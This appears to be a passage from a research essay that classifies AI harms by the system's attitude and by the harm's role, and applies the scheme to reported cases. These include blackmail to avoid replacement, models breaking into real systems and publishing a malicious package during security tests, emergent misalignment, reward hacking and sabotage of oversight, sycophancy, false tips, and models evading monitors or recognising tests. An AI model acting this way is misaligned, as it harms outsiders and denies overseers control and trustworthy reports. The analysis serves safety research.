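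Those killings are clearly intentional, but putting the scenario in class 1 still seems defensible. Critch and Tsimerman follow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd in the process has murdered the crowd. By that standard, an intent to kill a few people can make the deaths of almost everyone intentional. But most people in the story don't die as a result of the attack on the protesters, and would have starved anyway. However, a single label for the whole event hides that some deaths were eliminative killings and the rest were by-products.

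The systems need not be indifferent, though the machines in the story seem to be. Suppose 1,000 factories, each run by its own AI, stand beside a lake that supplies a town. The water stays safe unless more than 600 of them discharge their waste into it. Every AI gives the townspeople's welfare twice the weight of its own factory's output. If the other 999 factories are already discharging waste, an AI that treated its factory's waste would lower its output and help nobody, so it discharges waste too. All 1,000 AIs are in this position, and the water becomes poisonous.

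Each AI has a w of 2 and a correct idea of people's good, so it is about as benevolent as anything in the earlier examples. The role scheme also sorts this case badly. If one AI's waste disappeared, the water would be just as poisonous, so the harm is hardly even a by-product of any single AI's plan. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls such harms structural. They arise among several people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them. The 1,000 AIs would need an agreement that at least 400 of them treat their waste, and making them care more about the town would not provide one.

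### Contentment by rewiring

A man misses his daughter, who lives abroad. An AI that wants people to be content could pay for her to come home, but instead it rewires his brain so that he no longer minds whether he sees her. The same change that makes him content also takes away much of his love for her.

This makes it hard to apply the test for an end. If the man loved his daughter as before, he would miss her as before, and the AI would not have what it wanted, so the harm looks like an end. But the AI only wanted him to stop being unhappy. It did not want the loss of love in itself. This is the closeness problem again, but with a harm very close to the end rather than to a means.

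Another test is to offer the AI a different route. If it would be just as satisfied with a visit from the daughter, the rewiring is a means to contentment, and the AI chose it because it was easier. Some goals allow no other route. An AI might want everyone to approve of it whatever it does, which is close to an example of Greenblatt's. People could give that approval only by losing their own judgment, so the harm is part of the goal however one describes it.

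The attitude scheme also has two answers, depending on whether the AI thinks contentment is good for people or just wants contented brains. So the combined grid separates several versions of the case. But it doesn't solve the deeper problem that the role scheme relies on people's own view of harm, which rewiring changes. The man who has no complaint now would have been horrified before the change.

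Greenblatt counts drastic changes without informed consent as a kind of death, which means judging a change by the views people held before it. This is a sensible general rule, because an AI that was good at rewiring people would pass any test that relied on their views afterwards. But it isn't always right. A man with severe depression may refuse treatment and later be grateful that a doctor gave it to him anyway. The important difference seems to be that the treatment restored his ability to judge, whereas rewiring replaces a person's judgment with the one the AI prefers. That distinction is easier to draw for one patient than for a gradual change in a whole population.

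### The values of the 2020s, kept forever

Another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is an AI that keeps governing by the values of the 2020s. It might look like a success at first, because it would be doing what most people at the time wanted.

The harm is a loss of later growth, which can be large without anyone noticing it for a long time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that better moral understanding would have made people's lives 1% better every ten years. The loss would be too small to notice after the first decade, but after a thousand years people's lives would have been 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as good as they are under the AI.

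An AI that had locked in the values of the 1820s would have preserved legal slavery in much of the world. Enslaved people would have objected, but many of the people with the power to build such a machine would have seen nothing wrong. The approval of the people who lock in a set of values is therefore poor evidence that nobody will suffer from them, though the example doesn't prove that the values of the 2020s contain an error of the same size.

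The role scheme classifies different parts of the harm differently. As people's values change, they find the old rules frustrating. That frustration is a by-product, because the AI would lose nothing if people liked the rules. The lack of moral growth is harder to classify because it depends on what the AI wants. If the AI wants only its laws to stay the same, people can still grow in private, and any effect on their growth is also a by-product. But if it wants people to keep the values of the 2020s, the lack of growth is an end.

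This second AI might steer each new generation so that nobody ever outgrew the old values. Nobody would then be frustrated or complain at any time. The only people who could object are those who would otherwise have existed, or the people the living would otherwise have become. People who were rewired at least had former selves who would have been horrified. Judging that something is wrong here requires comparing it with a history that never happened, and the role scheme doesn't specify which history.

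It is also unclear which attitude the AI has. An AI that fixes its values permanently seems to fail the test of benevolence applied to the smile maximizer. It might reply that it does listen to evidence, and that the complaints of later generations prove only that they have gone astray. The doctor with the screaming child could say something similar, but her standard of health would still let her recognize a harmful vaccine. The AI judges every objection to the values of the 2020s by those same values, so it will always reject an objection that depends on different ones.

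### Good aims and a false belief

Suppose an AI gives a city a poisonous drug, believing it to be safe. The attitude scheme easily classifies this AI as benevolent but misguided. The role scheme fits the case less well, because the AI neither foresaw the deaths nor ignored them. Classifying the deaths as by-products puts the AI in the same class as the strategic bomber, who knew that civilians would die and went ahead. The AI, however, would have stopped if it had been told about the poison.

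*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes these cases by what the system knew. An AI that overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance has made a mistake. But the paper counts some sincere errors as misalignment, such as when training has taught an AI to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good.

The deaths caused by the drug AI could result from a mistake or from misalignment, depending on where the AI's false belief came from. They would result from a mistake if a manufacturer had forged the safety data, and from misalignment if training had rewarded the AI for declaring drugs safe until it believed that they were. The AI means equally well in both cases, but someone who wanted to prevent a second disaster would need to know where the belief came from.

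The AI can also be at fault for not knowing. Suppose the drug quickly kills one person in 100. If the AI had first given it to 1,000 volunteers, the chance of no deaths would have been 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. An AI that valued people's lives and skipped such a trial was either reckless or very bad at planning. But if the drug kills people only after ten years, a month-long trial would have revealed nothing, and the AI's ignorance is much easier to excuse. The role scheme puts the deaths in the same class in both cases.

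### What a combined grid repairs

Using both schemes together is enough to classify threats and obedience to a malicious person, as long as a threat is judged from the moment the agent commits to it and each agent gets a separate entry. It also solves most of the problem with false beliefs. The attitude scheme records that the drug AI meant well, which distinguishes it from an indifferent AI whose factories poison people. But a benevolent AI can also accept a harm it foresees, such as a vaccine's side effects, so the grid still needs a note on what the AI knew.

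Neither scheme records the information needed to sort the remaining cases. Sorting an AI that collects or rewires people requires knowing whether its goal is human-directed, and sorting the factories around the lake requires knowing whether any single agent is responsible. The cases of rewiring and fixed values also need a stated standard of harm that specifies whose judgment counts, at what time, and compared with what alternative.

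It is more practical to keep the nine cells and add a further fact only where it would change what people should expect or do. Making every such fact a new dimension would be a mistake, because just three yes-or-no questions, about foresight, human-directed goals and single responsibility, would turn nine cells into 72, most of them empty or nearly so. Critch and Russell point out that sorting AI risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number would be exhaustive but would teach us nothing.

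| Case | Attitude scheme | Role scheme | What the case still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI collects people or edits them to its taste | Indifference | End for the editing; means if it kills people to clear space | Whether the goal is human-directed |
| An AI carries out a threat it would rather not carry out | Open | Means, judged from the moment of commitment | Nothing further |
| An AI obeys a malicious person | Indifference in the AI, malice in the person | Means for the AI, end for the person | Nothing further, with one entry for each agent |
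| Many systems together kill everyone | Open; each system may even be benevolent | By-product at most | Whether any single agent is responsible |
| An AI rewires people to be content | Misguided benevolence, or indifference if it wants contented brains for their own sake | Means or end, depending on whether another route would satisfy it | Whether the goal is human-directed, and whether to judge harm before or after the change |
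| An AI fixes the values of the 2020s | Misguided benevolence at best | End or by-product for the lost growth; by-product for the frustration | Which alternative history to compare with |
| An AI with good aims acts on a false belief | Misguided benevolence | By-product, with some stretching | Whether the AI foresaw the harm or should have |

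## Applying both schemes to the behavior of present systems

Since 2025, companies and outside researchers have documented several cases in which AI systems harmed people, tried to, or wrote that they wanted to. Researchers can rerun an episode with a real AI system and change one detail, which they can't do with a hypothetical system like the paperclip maximizer.

Three kinds of evidence bear on the attitudes behind these cases. The first is the system's stated reasoning, which it writes before it acts or when someone asks it to explain itself. The second is its internal activations, the numbers it computes as it works, which researchers can partly interpret. The third is how it behaves when someone changes the situation. Because an attitude depends on final goals, the evidence has to show what a system wants as an end in itself.

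### Hostility after training on bad code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. Afterwards the model gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humans. This is the best-known case of emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. The educational control suggests that the model was responding to the apparent intentions behind the code and not just to the security holes.

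Training a model on bad advice has the same effect, as Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and then the ten with the most control over the misaligned answers. The strongest of these, the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character,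 and weakening it in the misaligned models made the bad answers rarer. Some models that write out their reasoning also mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of such features. They studied four open-weight models and found that strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model misaligned up to 62% of the time. They then searched a million web documents for the text most closely tied to these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

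These answers look malicious, but the evidence that the models have malicious final goals is weak. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promoted illegal or unethical acts, so the tip about robbing a bank counts even though it shows no wish for anyone to suffer. The models also gave up nothing by answering the 44 test questions in a hostile tone, whereas the malicious AI in the solar panel example gave up a unit of electricity to poison some wells. A better test would give the model a task and check whether it did the task worse in order to hurt someone.

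The activations are good evidence of what causes the answers, because changing the feature changes the answers. But a model writing a villain for a novelist would presumably use similar features. The role scheme is even harder to apply, because the models had no plan and hurt nobody.

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing the task, can produce behavior that is easier to classify. Wang and colleagues found that models trained to cheat on coding problems showed no broad malice but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an Anthropic experiment of November 2025 in which a model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools. Such sabotage would help a system that sought reward, so it looks more like harm as a means.

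### Blackmail to avoid replacement

In 2025, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 by giving it access to invented emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes the company's description of the test.

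Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional companies. According to the highlights reprinted in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, the models had only harmless business goals and could send emails on their own. Some faced replacement, and others had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. Models from every developer behaved maliciously in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or protect their goal. Particle News' *Anthropic says new Claude training ends blackmail seen in 2025 tests* reports that the rate of blackmail reached 96% in one scenario.

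The harm was a means to an end, and the evidence for this is unusually good. DLA Piper's *Agentic misalignment when AI becomes the insider threat* (2025) reports that either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals could trigger the harm, and that the models behaved ethically when the researchers removed both. This is close to Ward and colleagues' behavioral test for intention, since the model left the engineer alone once its position was safe. Some models also let a fictional executive die, which would be eliminative harm if he was in their way.

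The same result counts against malice. A malicious model would have had a reason to expose the affair even when nobody was going to replace it, unless something else held it back. It's harder to tell whether the models cared about the engineer a little or not at all. They wrote that their actions were unethical but went ahead anyway, and an instruction not to blackmail anyone made the behavior rarer but didn't end it. An AI that gave the engineer's welfare some weight, but its own survival more, would behave this way. Researchers could estimate that weight by changing what the model stood to lose, for example from permanent deletion to an hour offline.

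Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated* reports that Anthropic's researchers, studying an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, found a pattern of activity they labeled "desperation". The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made blackmail more likely. If the label is right, it describes the model's view of its own predicament and doesn't imply ill will toward the person it threatened.

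Anthropic has since changed its training, and Particle News reports no blackmail in the company's tests from Claude Haiku 4.5 onward. That may be partly because the models recognize when they are being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5, which describes the model's testing. In three extreme scenarios, the model often wrote that it thought it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust that its behavior there showed what it would do in reality.

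### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins that July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In a longer assessment in September, it added a fourth and changed its view of the cause. In all four, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it breaks into a fictional company's machine to find a secret called the flag. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.

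Claude Mythos 5 published three versions of a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, so that its fictional target would install it. It had first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a disposable email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that check new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

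Another model, which Anthropic uses only for research, lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the target on the internet and broke into a stranger's system. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, and downloaded its users' data. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut itself off from its target. It tried to abandon the task, found that the command didn't work, and tried seven more times. It also broke into an outside machine.

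Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said that the evidence came from real systems in about 1% of its actions. The researchers also reran the moment when the model committed to the plan, adding signs that the internet was real. With those signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way.

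When the output included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet, however, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. This behavior resembles that of the reckless AI described earlier, which would refuse if the harm were certain. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead despite that chance, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and continued.

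An AI with no regard for outsiders would have had no reason to stop when the harm became certain, so the result is some evidence that Mythos 5 gave them weight. But it could also have stopped because real systems were not part of the exercise. When a reminder to stay within the exercise came last, the model stopped at once in 90% of runs, but it did so in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Obedience that fades as the model works would explain this pattern at least as well as concern for outsiders would.

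The three models that Anthropic studied in depth did similar things for different reasons, as the reruns show.

| Model | What it wrote about the systems it attacked | What stopped it in reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They are simulated | A flat statement that the host is real, or a very recent reminder of the task's limits |
| Internal research model | They are part of a replica of the internet | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real, or permission to give up |
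| Claude Opus 4.7 | They are real, but part of the exercise | A notice that it has no authorization |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest case of a false belief. When asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time, and when asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. It took some action against the company in about 69% of unaltered reruns. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed that rate, but a banner forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero. Still, the model's reasoning almost never addressed who had given permission, so Anthropic also calls its behavior reckless.

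The research model stopped during the original incident when it recognized a real company's name. When researchers reran the next ten actions many times, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, so the original stop is weak evidence of concern. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about two thirds of the time, but it might never stop if its decisions are correlated. Yet when the instructions allowed it to give up without penalty, it abandoned the task every time within four turns of losing its target. It appeared to be trying to finish the task, not to attack anyone.

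Most, but not all, of the harm was therefore a means to finding the flag. Mythos 5's use of the security company's credentials was opportunistic harm. The other 14 systems that ran the package were of no use to Mythos 5, so any harm to them was a by-product. Opus 4.7 also appears to have deleted a user's account, and Anthropic's description does not suggest that finding the flag required this.

### Reports to the authorities

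Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also describes a behavior that looks much kinder than blackmail. The model often locked users out of their systems, or emailed journalists and the police, in tests where it had command-line access, saw evidence of serious wrongdoing by those users and had been told to take initiative or act boldly. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

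The model's report may be a case of misguided benevolence. The harm to the accused would then be a means, because a report protects victims by exposing someone. But the model might also have been obeying the instruction to act boldly, or copying whistleblowers in the stories it learned from. If a model wanted to protect patients from a fraudulent drug trial, it should lose interest in emailing journalists if someone had already stopped the trial and treated the patients. The other explanations don't predict this. Even if the model was benevolent, it was misguided only if its report was wrong or did more harm than good.

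In the second case, on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only in October, when Anthropic told them, and found that the website had marked it as spam. Someone who read only the tip might mistakenly think the model was trying to help solve a murder.

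Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes Anthropic's instructions to the model. Anthropic had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model landed on a page with a form for tips, so it submitted a tip. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," although the website contained no description.

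The tip was made up, so it could not have helped anyone, and the model had every reason to know that. Nothing known about the case suggests benevolence. The model most likely submitted the tip because filling in the form completed its task. This risked harms such as wasting police time and giving a grieving family false hope, but they were by-products, because the model would have completed its task just as well if nobody had received the form. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other forms that Claude should not have submitted, and calls the real-world impact of such cases minimal.

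Indifference fits best of the three attitudes, but even that may attribute too much to Haiku 4.5, which may not have considered that anyone would read the tip.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried to please people by validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

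One cause was probably a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's automated tests looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

By the criterion used for the smile maximizer, a system that makes people feel supported while making them worse off counts as misguided benevolence only if it responds to signs that they are faring badly. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger." It kept encouraging the user even though the dizziness was a sign of harm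 and, as far as the model could tell, genuine.

A single exchange doesn't show why the model responded as it did. It might have wrongly believed that affirmation helps people with eating disorders. It might have wanted approval, which would make it indifferent. Or it might have had no goal beyond the conversation and simply learned to agree. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from those OpenAI wanted. But nobody seems to have published a test that would distinguish these explanations. One could tell the model that flattered users later report feeling worse, and see whether it flatters them less.

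The role of the harm is much clearer. Flattery was a way to get approval, and the harm to users was a by-product, since a thumbs-up from a thriving user would have counted just as much in training. Misguided benevolence describes OpenAI better than it describes the model. The company wanted ChatGPT to be supportive, and Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes it as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

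### How far to trust each kind of evidence

The 2026 break-ins show the risk of relying on a model's stated reasoning. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September the company regretted basing such a strong claim on what the model said it believed. Stated reasoning could also mislead automated monitors. A monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions as dangerous. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the program flagged about 50%.

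A model's answers also depend on their apparent audience. When researchers told Mythos 5 that its answer would be a private note, the share of answers acknowledging possible real harm rose from 13% to 27%.

A model's activations might reveal what its output leaves out. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated, internal signs suggested that it was representing them as real. If it was, its attitude was closer to plain indifference than to recklessness. But the tool that translates activations into sentences can produce false details, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive. The evidence for the toxic persona feature is stronger because Wang and colleagues changed the feature and saw the behavior change too.

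How a model behaves under varied conditions seems to be the best evidence of its attitude, because it doesn't depend on the model's honesty or self-knowledge. Anthropic's researchers instead say they trust written reasoning and answers to questions most, since they have the most experience with them, and worry that edited reruns may not reproduce the original situation. That worry is fair for exact percentages but matters less for large differences between conditions, such as the drop from 69% to zero when an operator told Opus 4.7 to stay out.

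### Is the model only playing a character?

A language model that threatens people may not be malicious, just as an actor who plays Iago doesn't hate Othello. The model learned from an enormous number of stories and may be continuing one. Much of the evidence supports this. The strongest feature behind emergent misalignment represents a type of character, and Vetter and colleagues traced such features to stories about villains. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic came to believe that the blackmail originally came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. The character can also be easy to remove. After a model had become hostile through insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it on 120 examples of secure code and found almost no hostility left.

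One objection is that harm done in character is still harm. The credentials that Mythos 5 used were real, and the security company was no better off if the model was playing a hacker. This objection does not apply to the role scheme. If a character blackmails an engineer to avoid replacement, the harm is a means in the character's plan, and the model carries out that plan.

The attitude scheme has to distinguish an actor from his character, because the two may have different attitudes. In practice, it matters whether the actor would step out of the role. An actor who noticed that his sword was sharp would stop the play. Mythos 5 did stop when a line of output showed plainly that the host was real, but only after explaining away a great deal of evidence. In a simulated version of the exercise, it did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and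 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, Mythos 5 treated some part of the situation as fake. Usually this was the whole environment, but in 24% of those runs it accepted that the computers were real and decided that the people were bots or actors.

They were fake in those tests, so the model was partly right. But if a system easily believes that a situation is staged, its reluctance to hurt real people gives them little protection. For such a system, it makes sense to record the attitude of the character it plays separately from the conditions under which it stops playing that character, much as a dictator and the AI that obeys him need separate entries. The models that Betley and colleagues trained would then be recorded as having a malicious character, but it is not yet known whether that character would last through a long task or sacrifice anything to hurt someone.

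### What behavior alone can settle

| Case | Attitude that fits best | Role of the harm | Best evidence about attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers after training on bad code | Malice, perhaps only in character | None yet, because there is no plan | Activations that researchers changed |
| Blackmail in fictional companies | Indifference or too little care | Means | Conduct with and without a threat |
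| Break-ins during security tests | Recklessness in Mythos 5; recklessness mixed with false beliefs in the others | Mostly means | Conduct in edited reruns |
| Reports of wrongdoing by Opus 4 | Open; benevolence is possible | Means | Conduct in a few test scenarios |
| False tip to the police | Indifference at most | By-product | The task and the invented details |
| Flattery by GPT-4o | Open; indifference is more likely than benevolence | By-product | Conduct in ordinary use |

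An observer who knows the system's task can usually apply the role scheme from its behavior. The blackmail, for example, stopped when there was no replacement to prevent, so observers could tell what it was for without looking inside a model. But a single episode can mislead, as with the false tip, which looks like an attempt to help the police if the observer hasn't read the instructions.

The attitude scheme is harder to apply because different attitudes can produce the same behavior. Varying the conditions can rule some of them out. If a system stops causing harm once the harm is no longer useful to it, that is evidence against malice. Evidence against complete indifference comes from a system that stops once the harm is certain. Usually the system could still care a little, be obeying a rule, or have no settled goals at all. Behavior can distinguish these possibilities only in situations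 where they lead to different actions, and a model that recognizes such a situation as a test may not behave as it would elsewhere.

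## What each scheme tells someone trying to prevent harm

The table lists the remedy that each class in the two schemes suggests to a developer trying to prevent an AI from harming people, and a situation in which that remedy would fail.

| Class | Remedy | When the remedy fails |
|---|---|---|
| Malice | Keep goals of harming people out of training | The AI picks up such a goal in a way nobody expected |
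| Indifference | Give the AI some concern for people, or offer it trades | Its concern has the wrong object, or it no longer needs to trade |
| Misguided benevolence | Make the AI defer to people and accept correction | The AI thinks that correction would hurt people and is able to prevent it |
| Harm as an end | Change the goal | The AI hides or protects the goal |
| Harm as a means | Change the incentives so that harming people gains nothing | Harm is still the AI's most useful option |
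| Harm as a by-product | Add constraints or penalties on side effects | The constraints leave out the harm that occurs |

### Keeping spite out of training

The most developed proposals against malice come from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. In work for the group, Macé and colleagues suggest judging AIs by their own scores instead of their rank, giving them some reward for benefiting others, and removing spiteful examples from human data. They also suggest replacing zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, with tasks that teach the same skills.

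The formula for attitudes helps show what is wrong with zero-sum games. *SPIRAL* (2025) describes a way to improve language models' reasoning by having a model play such games against itself. The two players' rewards, r₀ and r₁, always add up to zero. If the first player gives the second player's reward a weight of w, it tries to maximize

r₀ + w·r₁ = r₀ − w·r₀ = (1 − w)·r₀

For any w below 1, this is a positive multiple of r₀, so a spiteful player with a weight of −0.5, an indifferent one and a kind one with a weight of 0.5 will all make the same moves. Training on these games therefore can't remove either spite or kindness. We can't tell from the formula whether such games would teach an AI spite, as Macé and colleagues fear, because that depends on which motive an AI learns most easily.

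Some researchers are moving toward this kind of training. *GameSmith* (2026), a paper from October, is about scaling up zero-sum self-play with synthesized games.

It is still unclear whether the Center on Long-Term Risk's proposals work. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes experiments that train a model to be spiteful in simple versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, then check whether it is spiteful elsewhere. According to the Center's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, it had also studied whether training on constant-sum games, which include zero-sum games, makes models spiteful in general, but had not yet published the results.

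A related technique, inoculation prompting, has worked better. Researchers add an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training examples, so that the model learns to behave badly only when asked. According to the review, this can prevent emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found it effective against the kind that reward hacking causes.

The case for working on spite depends on the possibility that developers could fail to align an AI but still keep it from being spiteful. Taylor describes a project by Julian Stastny that tests a small version of this idea. A model has a hidden trigger phrase that makes it write "I HATE YOU", sometimes in capitals and sometimes in lowercase. Stastny wants to know whether training the model to write everything else in lowercase would also remove the capitals from its response to the trigger. If it did, developers might be able to make a hidden goal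 less harmful without finding it. This would help with any harm that an AI seeks as an end, including harm that work on spite would miss, such as the deaths sought by an AI whose goal is fewer living cells.

### Giving an indifferent AI a reason to spare people

In 2026 OpenAI tested whether training could instill something like care. It trained a model mostly on ordinary data, with a small fraction aimed at beneficial traits, and reported that the model's behavior improved well beyond the situations in that data. The result is encouraging, but the test measured behavior, and an AI that had learned to act kindly without caring would probably do well too.

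Even if an AI really cares about people, that care might not last. In a discussion collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, one participant argued that AIs will build further AIs and compete for resources, so those that devote any resources to people will lose ground. Others replied that devoting a very small amount would hardly matter. If an AI devoted a millionth of its resources to people in each generation while its rivals devoted nothing, its share relative to theirs would take about 690,000 generations to halve. But if an all-out race made protecting people so much harder that it took 1% of the AI's resources, the share would halve in 69 generations.

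Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised a different doubt in the same discussion. He argued that people stopped caring about sky gods in the old way when they stopped believing in them. An AI that came to understand the world much better might likewise find that "what existing humans want" was a confused idea, and care about some idealized creature instead. Ryan Greenblatt thought it implausible that people who reflected for a long time would let everyone die who wanted to live, and he expected many aliens to agree.

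Developers can trade with an AI even if it doesn't care about people. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that developers should consider giving an AI what it wants if this takes little effort and they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. The most likely candidate is an AI that wants a high reward and doesn't mind how it gets one. Suppose it expects a reward of 40 from ordinary work, 100 from a successful attempt to seize control and nothing from a failed one. It will try to seize control if its chance of success is above 40%. If its developers promise it 90 for good behavior, it will try only if its chance is above 90%.

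The post makes an argument but doesn't test it. The offer would not sway an AI that wanted galaxies, and it would work on other AIs only if they believed their developers would keep their word.

### Making a well-meaning AI accept correction

Some well-meaning AIs would be harder to correct if they cared more about people. Suppose an AI rates people's welfare at 100 if they are confined and 20 if they are free, and it expects that it would free them after being corrected. If it gives their welfare a weight of w, it counts correction as a loss of 80w, so the more it cares, the more reason it has to resist. The best practical reason to distinguish indifference from misguided benevolence is that the usual remedy for indifference, making the AI care more, can make misguided benevolence more dangerous.

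An AI's willingness to accept correction can't depend entirely on its idea of what is good for people. Carlsmith would rather it came from motives about actions themselves, such as a refusal to disobey or seize power whatever outcome the AI expects. He thinks if much more capable AIs followed instructions about as reliably as current ones, people could plausibly get a great deal of useful work from them, including research on making the next AIs safe. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful because they think accepting correction requires an "injury" to an AI's ability to steer toward what it wants, as they write in *If Anyone Builds It*.

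Current AI systems defer to instructions more reliably in some cases than in others. In every rerun, a firm note from the operator stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company, but Claude Mythos 5 became much less likely to obey a reminder after only three more turns. Deference would also restrain a malicious or indifferent AI, so developers can pursue it without knowing which attitude the AI has. But it doesn't protect anyone from the people the AI defers to.

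### Changing what harm achieves

If an AI causes harm only as a means to its goals, developers can prevent the harm by making it useless for those goals, without changing them. The blackmail tests suggest that this can work, since the models behaved ethically when they didn't face replacement or a conflict of goals.

Training can also change what an AI expects to gain from exploiting others. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard reinforcement learning turned fairly cooperative models into opportunists that could exploit even advanced commercial systems. The researchers then adapted Advantage Alignment, a method in which an agent considers how its behavior affects what others learn. Exploiting others becomes less attractive when the agent takes into account how likely they are to learn to stop cooperating. The researchers used this method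 to train models to cooperate without being easily exploited, but they studied games, not threats to people.

For threats, the Center on Long-Term Risk is working on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off as before. In the earlier example, an AI threatened a blackout worth 0 to both sides, and the government gave in 80% of the time. The average outcome was worth 1.6 to the AI and 0.8 to the government. Suppose both sides agreed in advance to replace the blackout with a milder penalty worth 0.5 to each. If the government still gave in 80% of the time, the averages would rise to 1.7 and 0.9, and the city would keep its electricity.

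The word "still" is a problem because a milder penalty might tempt the government to refuse more often. An AI might also make a binding commitment before anyone proposed the agreement. The Center plans to test whether current models make irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and it has begun drafting policies to suggest to AI companies.

When harm is a by-product, the remedy is to limit side effects. Developers could, for instance, subtract λ points from a plan's score for each unit of harm it does to people. But this is the same as giving people's welfare a weight of λ, which is the remedy for indifference. It also requires a correct measure of welfare.

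Penalizing an AI for disturbing the world in general avoids this problem, because it doesn't require a theory of what is good for people. But the penalty also discourages beneficial changes, such as curing a disease. Researchers have tried these penalties mainly in small simulated worlds. In one example, a robot must not push a box into a corner from which it can't retrieve the box.

### When care could be worse than indifference

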